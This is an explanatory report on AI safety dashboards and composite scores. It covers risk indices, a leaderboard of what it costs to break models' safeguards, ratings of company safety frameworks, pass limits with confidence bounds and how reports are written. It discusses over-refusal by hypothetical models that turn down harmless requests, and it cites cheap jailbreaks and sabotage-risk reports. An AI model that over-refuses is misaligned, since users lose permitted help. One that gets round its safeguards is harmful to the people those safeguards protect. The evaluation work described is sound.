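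### When capability and safeguards rise together

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform in China that covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. A model gets a capability score and a safety score for each kind, and a Risk Index combines the two. The reasoning is that a model with weak safeguards is not very dangerous if it can't do much, and that a capable model is less dangerous if its safeguards are strong.

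The simplest index of this type, with both scores running from 0 to 100, would be

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

This formula is an illustration, not Concordia's own, but any index that rises with capability and falls with safety can behave the same way.

| | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| New model with much better safeguards | 80 | 75 | 20 |
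| New model with slightly better safeguards | 80 | 60 | 32 |

The first two models have the same risk score, but the new one depends much more on its safeguards. If an attacker completely bypassed the safeguards, safety would fall to 0 and risk would rise to 40 for the old model and 80 for the new one. The index can therefore stay flat while the potential harm from a safeguard failure grows. In the third row, safeguards improve but capability grows faster, so risk rises anyway.

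Concordia's 2026 findings could fit that third case. In May, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Both can be true if capabilities grew faster than safeguards improved. However, Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a reader should check that it rescored the older models before treating the rise as a trend. The May finding was visible only because Concordia scores misuse and loss of control separately.

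Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier" on a plot of capability against safety. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. The old model and the first new one in the table have the same risk score but would be far apart on this plot. The frontier always includes the riskiest model under any formula in which risk rises with capability and falls with safety, because a model that was both more capable and less safe would be riskier. People who disagree about the formula can so still agree on which models to examine first. A model on the frontier is not necessarily dangerous, though, because the least safe model is always on it, even if it can do very little.

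The plot doesn't show differences between the tests averaged into each score. In Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts on one biology test, but only 15% did on another. A safety score that combines such tests depends heavily on which ones it includes.

The first report also tracked the highest Risk Index any model had reached so far. Over a year, this record rose by 17% for chemical risks and by 50% for loss of control. A record can only rise or stay level, so a chart of records would show a rise in a model family's index but not a later fall. For example, the indices of three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose and then fell in every domain except loss of control.

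### Reporting the weakest point

An average is a poor guide to security, because an attacker who fails against one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead estimates what it would cost to break each model's safeguards. FAR.AI counts a domain's safeguards as broken when a single reusable attack succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in that domain.

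The July 2026 leaderboard compares four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 could be broken in every domain for $58, and in its weakest domain, cyberattacks, for $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

If we use $300 and $14,000 as the costs for the last three models, the average is about $7,100. That figure doesn't describe any of the four models, and it would barely change if Grok's cost fell to $1. An attacker who can choose any model can choose the cheapest one to attack, so FAR.AI stresses the weakest model. The weakest domain within each model matters for the same reason.

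A cost in dollars is also easier to interpret than a score from 0 to 100, and it doesn't change when another model joins the list. But it is an estimate of how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not a market price, and a skilled attacker might spend less. The figure for the two strongest models is only a lower limit, so readers can't use it to rank one above the other. The cutoff of three quarters also hides some failures, because a model would count as unbroken even if the best attack on it worked on 70% of requests in every domain.

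The leaderboard leaves out two things that other dashboards try to measure. One is how much harm a model could do once its safeguards were broken, which Concordia's capability score addresses. The other is how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. A model that refused everything would share first place, because it would be impossible to break by this definition.

### Sixty-five criteria with published weights

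Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions of equal weight. The table shows six of the companies.

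| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 7% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Analyzing risks | 21% | 28% | 13% | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 28% | 23% | 5% | 14% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 24% | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 18% | 16% | 16% |

Microsoft and Amazon have the same total score and fairly similar profiles. xAI and NVIDIA also tie, but xAI does better at identifying and analyzing risks and much worse at setting out what it would do about them. A regulator who wanted xAI and NVIDIA to improve their scores would need to ask each for different things.

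Because the table gives the dimension scores, a reader can test how much the ranking depends on the weights. Anthropic's one-point lead comes mainly from governance. If the weight on governance fell from 25% to below 19%, and the other three dimensions split the rest equally, OpenAI would lead.

Readers can also use published weights to calculate how much a single criterion contributes to the overall score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the weights for an earlier round of framework scores. Coverage of known risks has half the weight in its group, the group has 40% of the weight in risk identification, and risk identification makes up 25% of the total. The criterion therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, of the overall score. By the same calculation, the expertise of outside testers who look for unknown risks contributes about 0.5%. The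 Institute's 2026 index still draws on SaferAI's criteria, but its reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for that index.

Stelling and colleagues also report a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best score on every criterion. The ceiling is 51%, compared with a median of 18%. For governance the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying practices that others already use. For risk analysis the ceiling is 28% and the median 17%, which suggests that even the best frameworks are weak there. An overall average would not separate these two problems.

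Some criteria deliberately allow compensation. A framework with no robust internal evaluations can still get full marks if it commits to robust third-party evaluations, because either kind would serve the same purpose. That is a much sounder reason to allow compensation than the two components happening to be in the same average.

The ratings cover what companies have promised, not what they do. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. The focus on promises also explains why Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here, at 21% to 20%, but well below it in the *AI Safety Index*, which also considers testing and research. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Readers can check that score against the published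 quotations and reasoning.

### What a headline number is for

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for rating companies publicly. When one company adopts a safety practice, a comparison makes it harder for others to call the practice unrealistic. A poor rating can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation with regulators or potential employees. Detailed ratings show companies what to fix, and repeated ratings let outsiders follow the companies' progress. Investors and regulators can also use the results.

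Most of these benefits come from scores on individual criteria. A headline number adds a quick comparison that people can remember and repeat, which helps attract attention. The web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists coverage of earlier editions in the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and many other outlets.

Press coverage can also report more than the overall grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened pledges in its headline and identified existential safety as the industry's weakest category, which a list of overall grades would not have shown. It also noted that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

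There is little evidence that these ratings make companies safer. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index and published a more detailed framework. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the Institute's survey, and four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. New laws in the United States and Europe were also pushing companies to publish fuller frameworks, so the ratings can't fully explain even the improvements.

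The headline number is therefore mainly useful as a way into the details, and dashboards should be judged on how easily a reader can get from the number to those details. SaferAI's ratings make this easiest, because a reader can recompute the total, change the weights and look up the reason for a score. The Future of Life Institute lets readers see six domain grades and the underlying evidence, but not the judgments that connect them. The announcement of the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index gave an average for Claude Opus 4.5, the model the index rated safest, without its six component scores, so readers could not tell whether the model was unusually honest or unusually cautious.

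Publishers can print the weakest component's grade beside the overall grade, as in "Anthropic: C+ overall, D+ on existential safety." This loses much less information than a single grade and is short enough for a headline, so it can attract the same attention.

### Questions to ask about any dashboard

- **Can you recompute one total?** Choose a company or model and try to reproduce its headline number from the published components. If the result is different, find out whether rounding, weights or missing data explain the gap.
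- **How far could the worst component fall?** Set it to the worst possible score and recalculate. If neither the grade nor the ranking changes, the headline number tells you almost nothing about that component.
- **What would a model that refuses everything score?** If it would do well, look for a separate measure of over-refusal before comparing models.
- **Which components change with general ability?** A model that becomes more knowledgeable can look safer on one test and more dangerous on another without any change in its safeguards.
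- **Is the new edition comparable with the old one?** Check for changes in the tests, reviewers, weights or models. A record high or a rescaled score needs extra care.
- **Does the score measure promises, test results or conduct?** A company can do well on one and badly on another, and a total that mixes them will not show which.
- **Who produced the ratings?** Look for ties to the companies and for a position on policy, then check whether the published evidence is detailed enough for someone with a different view to test the scores.

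## Setting limits that each component must meet

A very poor result on one component may barely change an average, as the company grades in the *AI Safety Index* showed. A gate is a limit on one component that a system must meet whatever its other scores are, so a good average can't hide a failure on that component. A team first rejects every system that misses a gate, then uses the composite to rank the rest.

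*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives the rule as a formula:

Pass = [*S* ≥ *τ*] × [*U*₁ ≤ *η*₁] × [*U*₂ ≤ *η*₂] × …

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so one false condition makes the product 0. *S* is the composite score and *τ* is the minimum it must reach. For each gate, *η* is the highest error rate the team will accept, and *U* is an upper confidence bound on the system's true error rate. The paper's gates cover amounts, plus and minus signs, currencies and account numbers, among other things.

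### Choosing the limits

A team starts by naming the components where good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. Which components these are depends on how people will use the system. A wrong date does limited harm in a search index but can be critical when the date sets a legal deadline, so the financial paper grades each field by its role in the work.

Next, the team sets a limit for each critical component. A component with a target needs limits above and below it. If the developer who wants warnings on 40% of medical answers and 20% of legal ones accepts a deviation of 5 points either way, a model that adds them to 50% and 10% fails on both components, even though its average deviation is zero. Separate limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal similarly reject models that are too permissive or too strict.

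Groups whose scores can deviate in opposite directions also need their own limits. After unlearning with FaLW, the image classifier scored within 0.2 points of its reference on the whole forget set but 9.5 points below it on the rarest classes. It would pass a 5-point limit on the whole set but fail if the same limit applied to each group.

As with weights, the team should fix the limits before it sees any results. If the model has an adjustable setting, such as a refusal threshold, the team should tune it on one set of requests and test it once on another. If no setting meets every limit, the system does not qualify. The financial paper rules out relaxing the limits afterward.

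Finally, the team compares each limit with a confidence bound instead of the measured rate. For a two-sided limit, the whole confidence interval has to fit between its two ends. With 100 medical questions, a 90% interval around 40% runs from about 32% to 48%. Even a model that scored exactly on the 40% target would fail a limit of 35% to 45%, so the test needs more questions.

### What a test with no failures shows

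A model that never fails a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts, so a test with no failures does not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*.

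| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. The financial paper warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and the same applies to rewordings of one prompt. If 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. The judge's mistakes also affect the bound. If a judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, a 1% bound on the failures it reports means a bound of about 1.2% on actual failures.

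An upper bound also protects against lucky results when a model has some failures. Suppose the limit on harmful compliance is 10% and the test has 500 harmful requests. To keep its upper bound below 10%, a model can carry out at most 38 of them, or 7.6%. The table shows how often models with different true rates of harmful compliance would pass.

| True rate of harmful compliance | Passes if the measured rate is at most 10% | Passes if the upper bound is at most 10% |
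|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost always | more than 99% of the time |
| 8% | 95% | 41% |
| 9% | 81% | 15% |
| 11% | 26% | 1% |

A team that used the measured rate would pass a model with a true rate of 11% about a quarter of the time. A team that used the bound would almost never make that error, but it would also fail most models with a true rate of 9%, which meet the limit.

### Models A, B and C at the gates

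Suppose a developer accepts at most 10% harmful compliance and at most 30% over-refusal. Each model receives 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and the upper bounds are in parentheses.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, limit 10% | 5% (7%), pass | 45% (49%), fail | 25% (28%), fail |
| Over-refusal, limit 30% | 45% (49%), fail | 5% (7%), pass | 25% (28%), pass |

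All three fail, although each averages 75. A is too strict and B is far too permissive. C is moderately permissive, and it passes on over-refusal because the test included 500 benign requests. With only 100, its upper bound would be 33% and it would fail both gates.

The two limits together also require a minimum *d′*, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. Refusing 90% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones requires a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81. A and B have a *d′* of 1.77. With a threshold that refuses exactly 90% of harmful requests, either would refuse 31% of benign ones, just over the second limit. C has a *d′* of 1.35 and would refuse 47%. The developers of A and B therefore need a different threshold and a slightly better model, while C's developer needs a much better model.

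### The case against gates

Every extra limit gives an acceptable system another chance to fail. Suppose a system really meets ten limits and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten. That chance could be as high as 95% if the tests always pass or fail together, or as low as 50% if no two tests fail together.

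Exam researchers, who have studied this problem for decades, call a rule conjunctive if candidates must pass every part, and compensatory if only the total or average counts. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, simulated Dutch first-year students who took 8 or 12 exams, graded from 1 to 10. Each simulated student had known true scores as well as exam results that included luck, so Yocarini could count the wrong decisions. "Qualified" in the table means that a student's true scores satisfy the rule in that row.

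| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Average of at least 5.5, no grade below 4 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| Every grade at least 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
| Every grade at least 6.5 | 42% | 7% | 10% |

Averaging rarely fails a qualified student but passes many unqualified ones, and requiring a pass on every exam does the reverse. The 62% applies to a small group, since the published averages imply that about 7% of students were unqualified under the first rule, compared with about 70% under the third. These results combine conditions with different numbers of resits.

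Neither rule always produces fewer wrong decisions. At a required grade of 6.5, the conjunctive rule produced fewer overall, mainly because few students were qualified and it correctly failed nearly everyone else. But it also failed 42% of the qualified students.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and a practical exam. Their statistical model estimated that 2.3% of the students fell short of the standard in at least one part. It also estimated that about 17% of those students would pass anyway, and that 3.5% of the qualified students would fail. Because nearly all the students were qualified, almost two thirds of those who failed would be qualified. If most models tested against a limit really meet it, many of the failures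 could likewise be false alarms.

Separate limits can also waste information. Yocarini cites Frederic Lord, a psychometrician who showed in 1962 that separate pass marks are not the best rule when scores contain measurement error, even if the true standard is to be good enough in every subject. A student who narrowly fails one exam but excels in closely related ones was probably unlucky. The same reasoning applies to a model that narrowly misses a limit on SORRY-Bench after an excellent result on HarmBench, since abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. But it doesn't support averaging harmful compliance with over-refusal, because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other.

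People who run high-stakes exams often accept more false failures to get fewer false passes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes professional licensing tests that add a few must-pass items to a compensatory total, because the public relies on these tests to keep unprepared people out of jobs such as testing drinking water. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that health educators often want students to pass every paper, although compensatory scores tend to be more reliable. Both positions are reasonable, because an average can measure overall ability very reliably without showing whether a student is safe at one essential task.

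### When compensation is right

Compensation makes sense when several components measure the same thing with noise. Suppose a developer has five sets of 100 similar harmful requests, limits the measured compliance rate to 10%, and tests a model whose true rate is 8% on every set. The model passes only 38% of the time if it must meet the limit on each set separately, but 95% of the time if the developer pools the 500 requests. Pooling also lets a model with a true rate of 12% pass 9% of the time, compared with less than 1% under separate limits, but the developer can reduce that risk by using a confidence bound on the pooled rate.

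Yocarini recommends allowing compensation only between courses whose results are strongly correlated, and allowing less of it as courses become more specialized. Introductory psychology courses may be partly interchangeable, but a specialist needs every advanced course. For AI models, a correlation table can help identify components to pool, but a high correlation is not enough to justify pooling them. Failures on biological weapons and on insults could be closely correlated across models, but a good score on one should not make up for a poor score on the other.

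Compensation also suits harms that people really would exchange. The financial paper gives an example in money. Sending a field to a human reviewer is cheaper than accepting the software's answer when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the software is right, *r* is the probability that the field is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 1% of fields wrong. If an error costs $1,000, review pays whenever *q* is below 98.5%. If an error costs $10, it pays only when *q* is below 49%. Savings on reviewers can therefore justify some extra errors, but the paper still makes the team choose the cheapest policy from among those that pass every gate.

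Trading one failure for the other is harder to defend when they harm different people. A needless refusal inconveniences the user, while a harmful answer may injure someone who has never used the model.

Many assessments combine averaging with separate limits. According to Onishi (2018), candidates taking the clinical skills exam for US medical licensing had to pass three parts separately: the clinical encounter, communication and spoken English. Within the clinical encounter, a strong score on one element could make up for a weak one on another. A safety score can work the same way, averaging results within groups of similar tests and setting a limit that each group must meet.

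### Reducing false failures

Longer tests reduce false failures without making it easier for a bad model to pass. With a limit of 10%, a model with a true rate of 9% passes the bound test 15% of the time with 500 requests and 76% of the time with 5,000.

**Fewer gates** also make an acceptable system less likely to be rejected. If it has a 95% chance of passing each gate and the gates are independent, it will pass all of them 86% of the time with three gates and 60% of the time with ten. A team can reduce the number of gates by pooling similar tests and keeping gates only for harms that would stop a release.

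**Adjusted error rates** account for the number of gates. An acceptable system needs a 99.5% chance of passing each of ten independent gates to have a 95% chance of passing them all. If its true failure rate is 8% and the limit is 10%, reaching 99.5% takes about 3,500 requests per gate, compared with about 2,200 for 95%.

The financial paper also describes a correction in the other direction. If a team wants to be 95% confident that ten bounds are all correct at once, it can calculate each one at 99.5% confidence. The pass decision does not need this correction, because a system that exceeds even one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate for that limit, and so at most a 5% chance of passing every gate. Applying the correction would fail more systems that meet every limit.

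**A margin with retesting** gives a second chance to systems that meet the limit but fail the test through bad luck. Developers can create the margin by aiming well below the limit, since a model with a true rate of 5% almost always passes a test with a 10% limit. The team should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted chance of a false pass between them. With two attempts, each on new requests and each using a 97.5% confidence bound, a model above the limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

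Unlimited retesting would defeat the purpose of the gate. The Heidelberg students could retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimate that, if students' knowledge stayed the same, these retakes would raise the share of unqualified students who passed from 17% to 53% and lower the share of qualified students who failed from 3.5% to 0.2%. Students usually study between attempts, but the assumption holds exactly for a model retested without changes.

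Möltner and colleagues suggest a strict first test, then a second with questions chosen to separate candidates near the pass mark. For a limit on a failure rate, the second test should instead use a larger sample of the same kinds of request, because harder or easier requests would change the rate.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers systemic risks (large-scale harms) from the most advanced models, and it requires a separate decision on each risk. Developers must determine whether "each identified systemic risk" is acceptable, and also whether "the overall systemic risk" is. They may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The overall judgment is therefore an additional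 requirement, and a good overall result cannot excuse one unacceptable risk.

However, the developers write the limits themselves. For each risk, they normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies therefore have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. They can revise their frameworks later but must record what changed and why.

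The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak evaluations, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. It does not set a confidence level, and risk estimates can be expressed in words, such as "moderate". A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The acceptance rules do not limit how many times the developer can repeat this process or set a maximum for over-refusal.

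METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework based on the Code, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One of its tiers begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a developer tests a model on only 20 of these challenges, it can claim with 95% confidence that the model is below the tier only if the model solves five or fewer. If the model solves eight, its measured rate is 40%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is above 50%.

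### Company thresholds

Companies also set thresholds separately for each type of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies as of December 2025 and finds capability thresholds in nine. The table shows four of them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Areas covered | What follows at the threshold |
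|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No deployment until risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Development stops if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" |
| Amazon | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | The team applies "appropriate safeguards" |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | A risk level from low to critical informs safeguards and deployment |

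Under these policies, weak hacking skills do not offset dangerous knowledge of biology. A model that crosses a capability threshold can still pass the gate, which is the later decision about whether its safeguards are good enough. The policies use words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", which leave that decision to the company's judgment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly allows overall judgment to override a missed standard. Version 3.4 lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, along with the safeguards the whole industry should have at each threshold. Anthropic does not promise to meet those standards unless its competitors do. In its regular risk reports, it assesses each threat, then the overall risk, and then whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief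 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination".

If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create, the policy also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It promises to deal with stricter legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy does not override what the EU Code requires of companies that sign it.

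Anthropic defends this flexibility by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite takes responsibility for the move away from "hard commitments" and notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

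It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgment alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage.

An organization that allows overrides can still keep a missed limit visible by recording the result as a failure, along with the size of the miss, who approved the release and why. If it instead changes the limit to fit the result, readers will see only a pass.

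## Writing the report

A release committee sees only what the testing team puts in its report. If the report gives a single total, the committee can't tell from it whether a limit was missed or in which direction an error went, even if the team measured both carefully. The table lists what a report should include and the problem each item reveals.

| What to print | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| For each component, the target, result, signed deviation, count and 95% interval | Errors that cancel or compensate, and results too imprecise to act on |
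| What a higher number means, in words | Reversed scales |
| The result for each group, with the worst group named | Opposite errors within one component |
| Where two outcomes concern the same run, the number of runs with each combination | Agents that look safe because they fail at their tasks |
| Flips since the previous version, in each direction | Lost refusals offset by gained ones |
| Each limit, and whether the system met it | A failure behind a good average |
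| For any composite, the formula, weights and range of ranks under other reasonable weights | Rankings that depend on the weights |

Counts matter because a percentage doesn't show how many trials were run. A failure rate of 0% means much less after 30 trials than after 3,000.

Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED) recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, which gives a confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that succeeds on 87 may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

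Two models can really differ even when their intervals overlap. If both answered the same questions, comparing their flips may reveal the difference, which is one reason to report flips as well.

The report should also explain what an interval covers. In its statistical guidance AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. A committee deciding about real use needs the interval for accuracy on similar questions, which is usually wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test.

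Writing down what a number means can reveal that it counts two opposite errors. In a pilot program called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested applications on three tasks: giving information about TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. Annotators recorded a "guardrail violation" if an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. After calibration they recorded 49 violations in 267 judgments, but a reader can't tell how many were leaks and how many were needless refusals.

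Composite scores need the most explanation. The OECD warns in notes on its own indexes that users often misinterpret composite scores because they can't see how the scores were built. It therefore states that it rescaled every indicator to between 0 and 1, weighted the results and added them up. It also used random simulations to test how much the scores depend on the weights.

### The three models, reported in full

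Suppose a release committee reads the sentence "Models A, B and C each score 75 on safety." The pass mark is 70 and B is the cheapest to run, so the committee would probably release B. Adding an interval to the total would only make the committee more confident, because with 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts, each model's interval runs from about 72 to 78, entirely above the pass mark.

Suppose the team had also set two limits in advance. A model must refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts and at most 30% of benign ones, and it meets a limit only if the whole 95% interval for its refusal rate falls within that limit. In the next table, deviations are negative when the model refuses too little and positive when it refuses too much.

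| Model and prompts | Target | Refused | 95% interval | Signed deviation | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 100% | 380 of 400 (95%) | 92.4–96.7% | −5 | at least 90% | Yes |
| A, benign | 0% | 180 of 400 (45%) | 40.2–49.9% | +45 | at most 30% | **No** |
| B, harmful | 100% | 220 of 400 (55%) | 50.1–59.8% | −45 | at least 90% | **No** |
| B, benign | 0% | 20 of 400 (5%) | 3.3–7.6% | +5 | at most 30% | Yes |
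| C, harmful | 100% | 300 of 400 (75%) | 70.5–79.0% | −25 | at least 90% | **No** |
| C, benign | 0% | 100 of 400 (25%) | 21.0–29.5% | +25 | at most 30% | Yes |

A second table gives the remaining items, with invented figures. Each harmful prompt has a benign counterpart, and the 400 pairs are split equally among four topics.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | Benign medical prompts: refused 70 of 100 (60–78%) | Harmful cybersecurity prompts: carried out 60 of 100 (50–69%) | Harmful fraud prompts: carried out 40 of 100 (31–50%) |
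| Pairs with both prompts handled correctly | 214 of 400 | 206 of 400 | 228 of 400 |
| Harmful prompts: refusals lost since previous version | 6 | 48 | 31 |
| Harmful prompts: refusals gained since previous version | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Refusals lost when the previous version ran twice | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Composite: 0.5 × harmful refused + 0.5 × benign answered | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Composite with a weight of 0.3 to 0.7 on harmful prompts | 67 to 83 | 83 to 67 | 75 |
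| Rank over the same weights | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2, or tied for 1 |

The summary above these tables could read:

> We recommend releasing none of the three models, because each misses a limit. B has the worst result. It carried out 180 of 400 harmful requests, including 60 of 100 on cybersecurity, and has lost 48 refusals since the previous version. C carried out 100 of 400. A meets the limit on harmful requests but refused 180 of 400 harmless ones, including 70 of 100 medical questions. We should retest A with a looser refusal setting, B with a stricter one, and C after more training.

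The committee would now block B, the model it was about to release. The same tables could support a different decision for another product. If the owner of a specialist tool had decided in advance to accept refusals of up to 50% of benign prompts, A would narrowly meet both limits, and B and C would still fail.

C's total refusals fell by only one, but its row of flips shows that it didn't refuse 31 prompts that the previous version had refused. When the previous version ran twice, the second run dropped 9 of the first run's refusals.

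Picking the worst group after seeing the results makes that group look somewhat worse than it is, as taking a minimum does. If A's true refusal rate were 45% on all four benign topics, this effect would add only about 5 points, so it can't explain a result of 70%.

### Composite outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many trials combine several events, such as death, heart attack and stroke, and count the patients who have at least one of them. The combined outcome gives researchers more events to analyze, so they need fewer patients. But a treatment can reduce one event while increasing another.

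*Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (POISE Study Group, 2008) compared metoprolol, a beta blocker, with a placebo in patients at risk of heart problems, who received one or the other around the time of an operation. The table shows their outcomes within 30 days.

| | Metoprolol (4,174 patients) | Placebo (4,177 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined outcome** | 244 (5.8%) | 290 (6.9%) |
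| Cardiovascular death | 75 (1.8%) | 58 (1.4%) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 152 (3.6%) | 215 (5.1%) |
| Nonfatal cardiac arrest | 21 (0.5%) | 19 (0.5%) |
| **Outside the combined outcome** | | |
| Death from any cause | 129 (3.1%) | 97 (2.3%) |
| Stroke | 41 (1.0%) | 19 (0.5%) |

The combined outcome improved significantly, so reporting it alone would have made metoprolol look like a success. For every 1,000 patients, the drug prevented about 15 nonfatal heart attacks but led to about 8 more deaths and 5 more strokes. The difference in cardiovascular deaths could be due to chance, but the increases in total deaths and strokes were statistically significant.

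The investigators reported strokes in both the abstract and the paper, although strokes were not part of the combined outcome. A full list of that outcome's components would have left them out. An AI safety report likewise needs to report serious harms that its composite does not count.

Under CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials that many medical journals endorse, researchers should report the result of every primary and secondary outcome, with an effect size and its precision. Its 2022 extension on outcomes adds that they should define every component of a composite.

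The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) treats each component's results as important for interpreting the composite. Under the guidance, a good composite result does not show that a drug works on any particular component. A company that wants to claim this has to plan a separate test in advance and control the risk of false positives across all its tests. A developer whose composite safety score improves should be equally careful about claiming that the model has become better at refusing harmful requests.

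Reporting rules have not been enough to make reports clear. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 40 trials published in 2008. Only 24 gave reliable estimates for both the composite and its components. In 28 trials the components differed in importance, and 20 of those combined death with hospital admission. Of the 16 trials with a statistically significant composite result, 11 had abstracts that wrongly implied the benefit extended to the most important component.

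### What guidance for AI asks for

Guidance on AI evaluation is clearer about measuring components separately than about reporting them separately. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61.2% define what they measure as a combination of several parts. In their checklist, they recommend measuring each part separately, though they accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate. They found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

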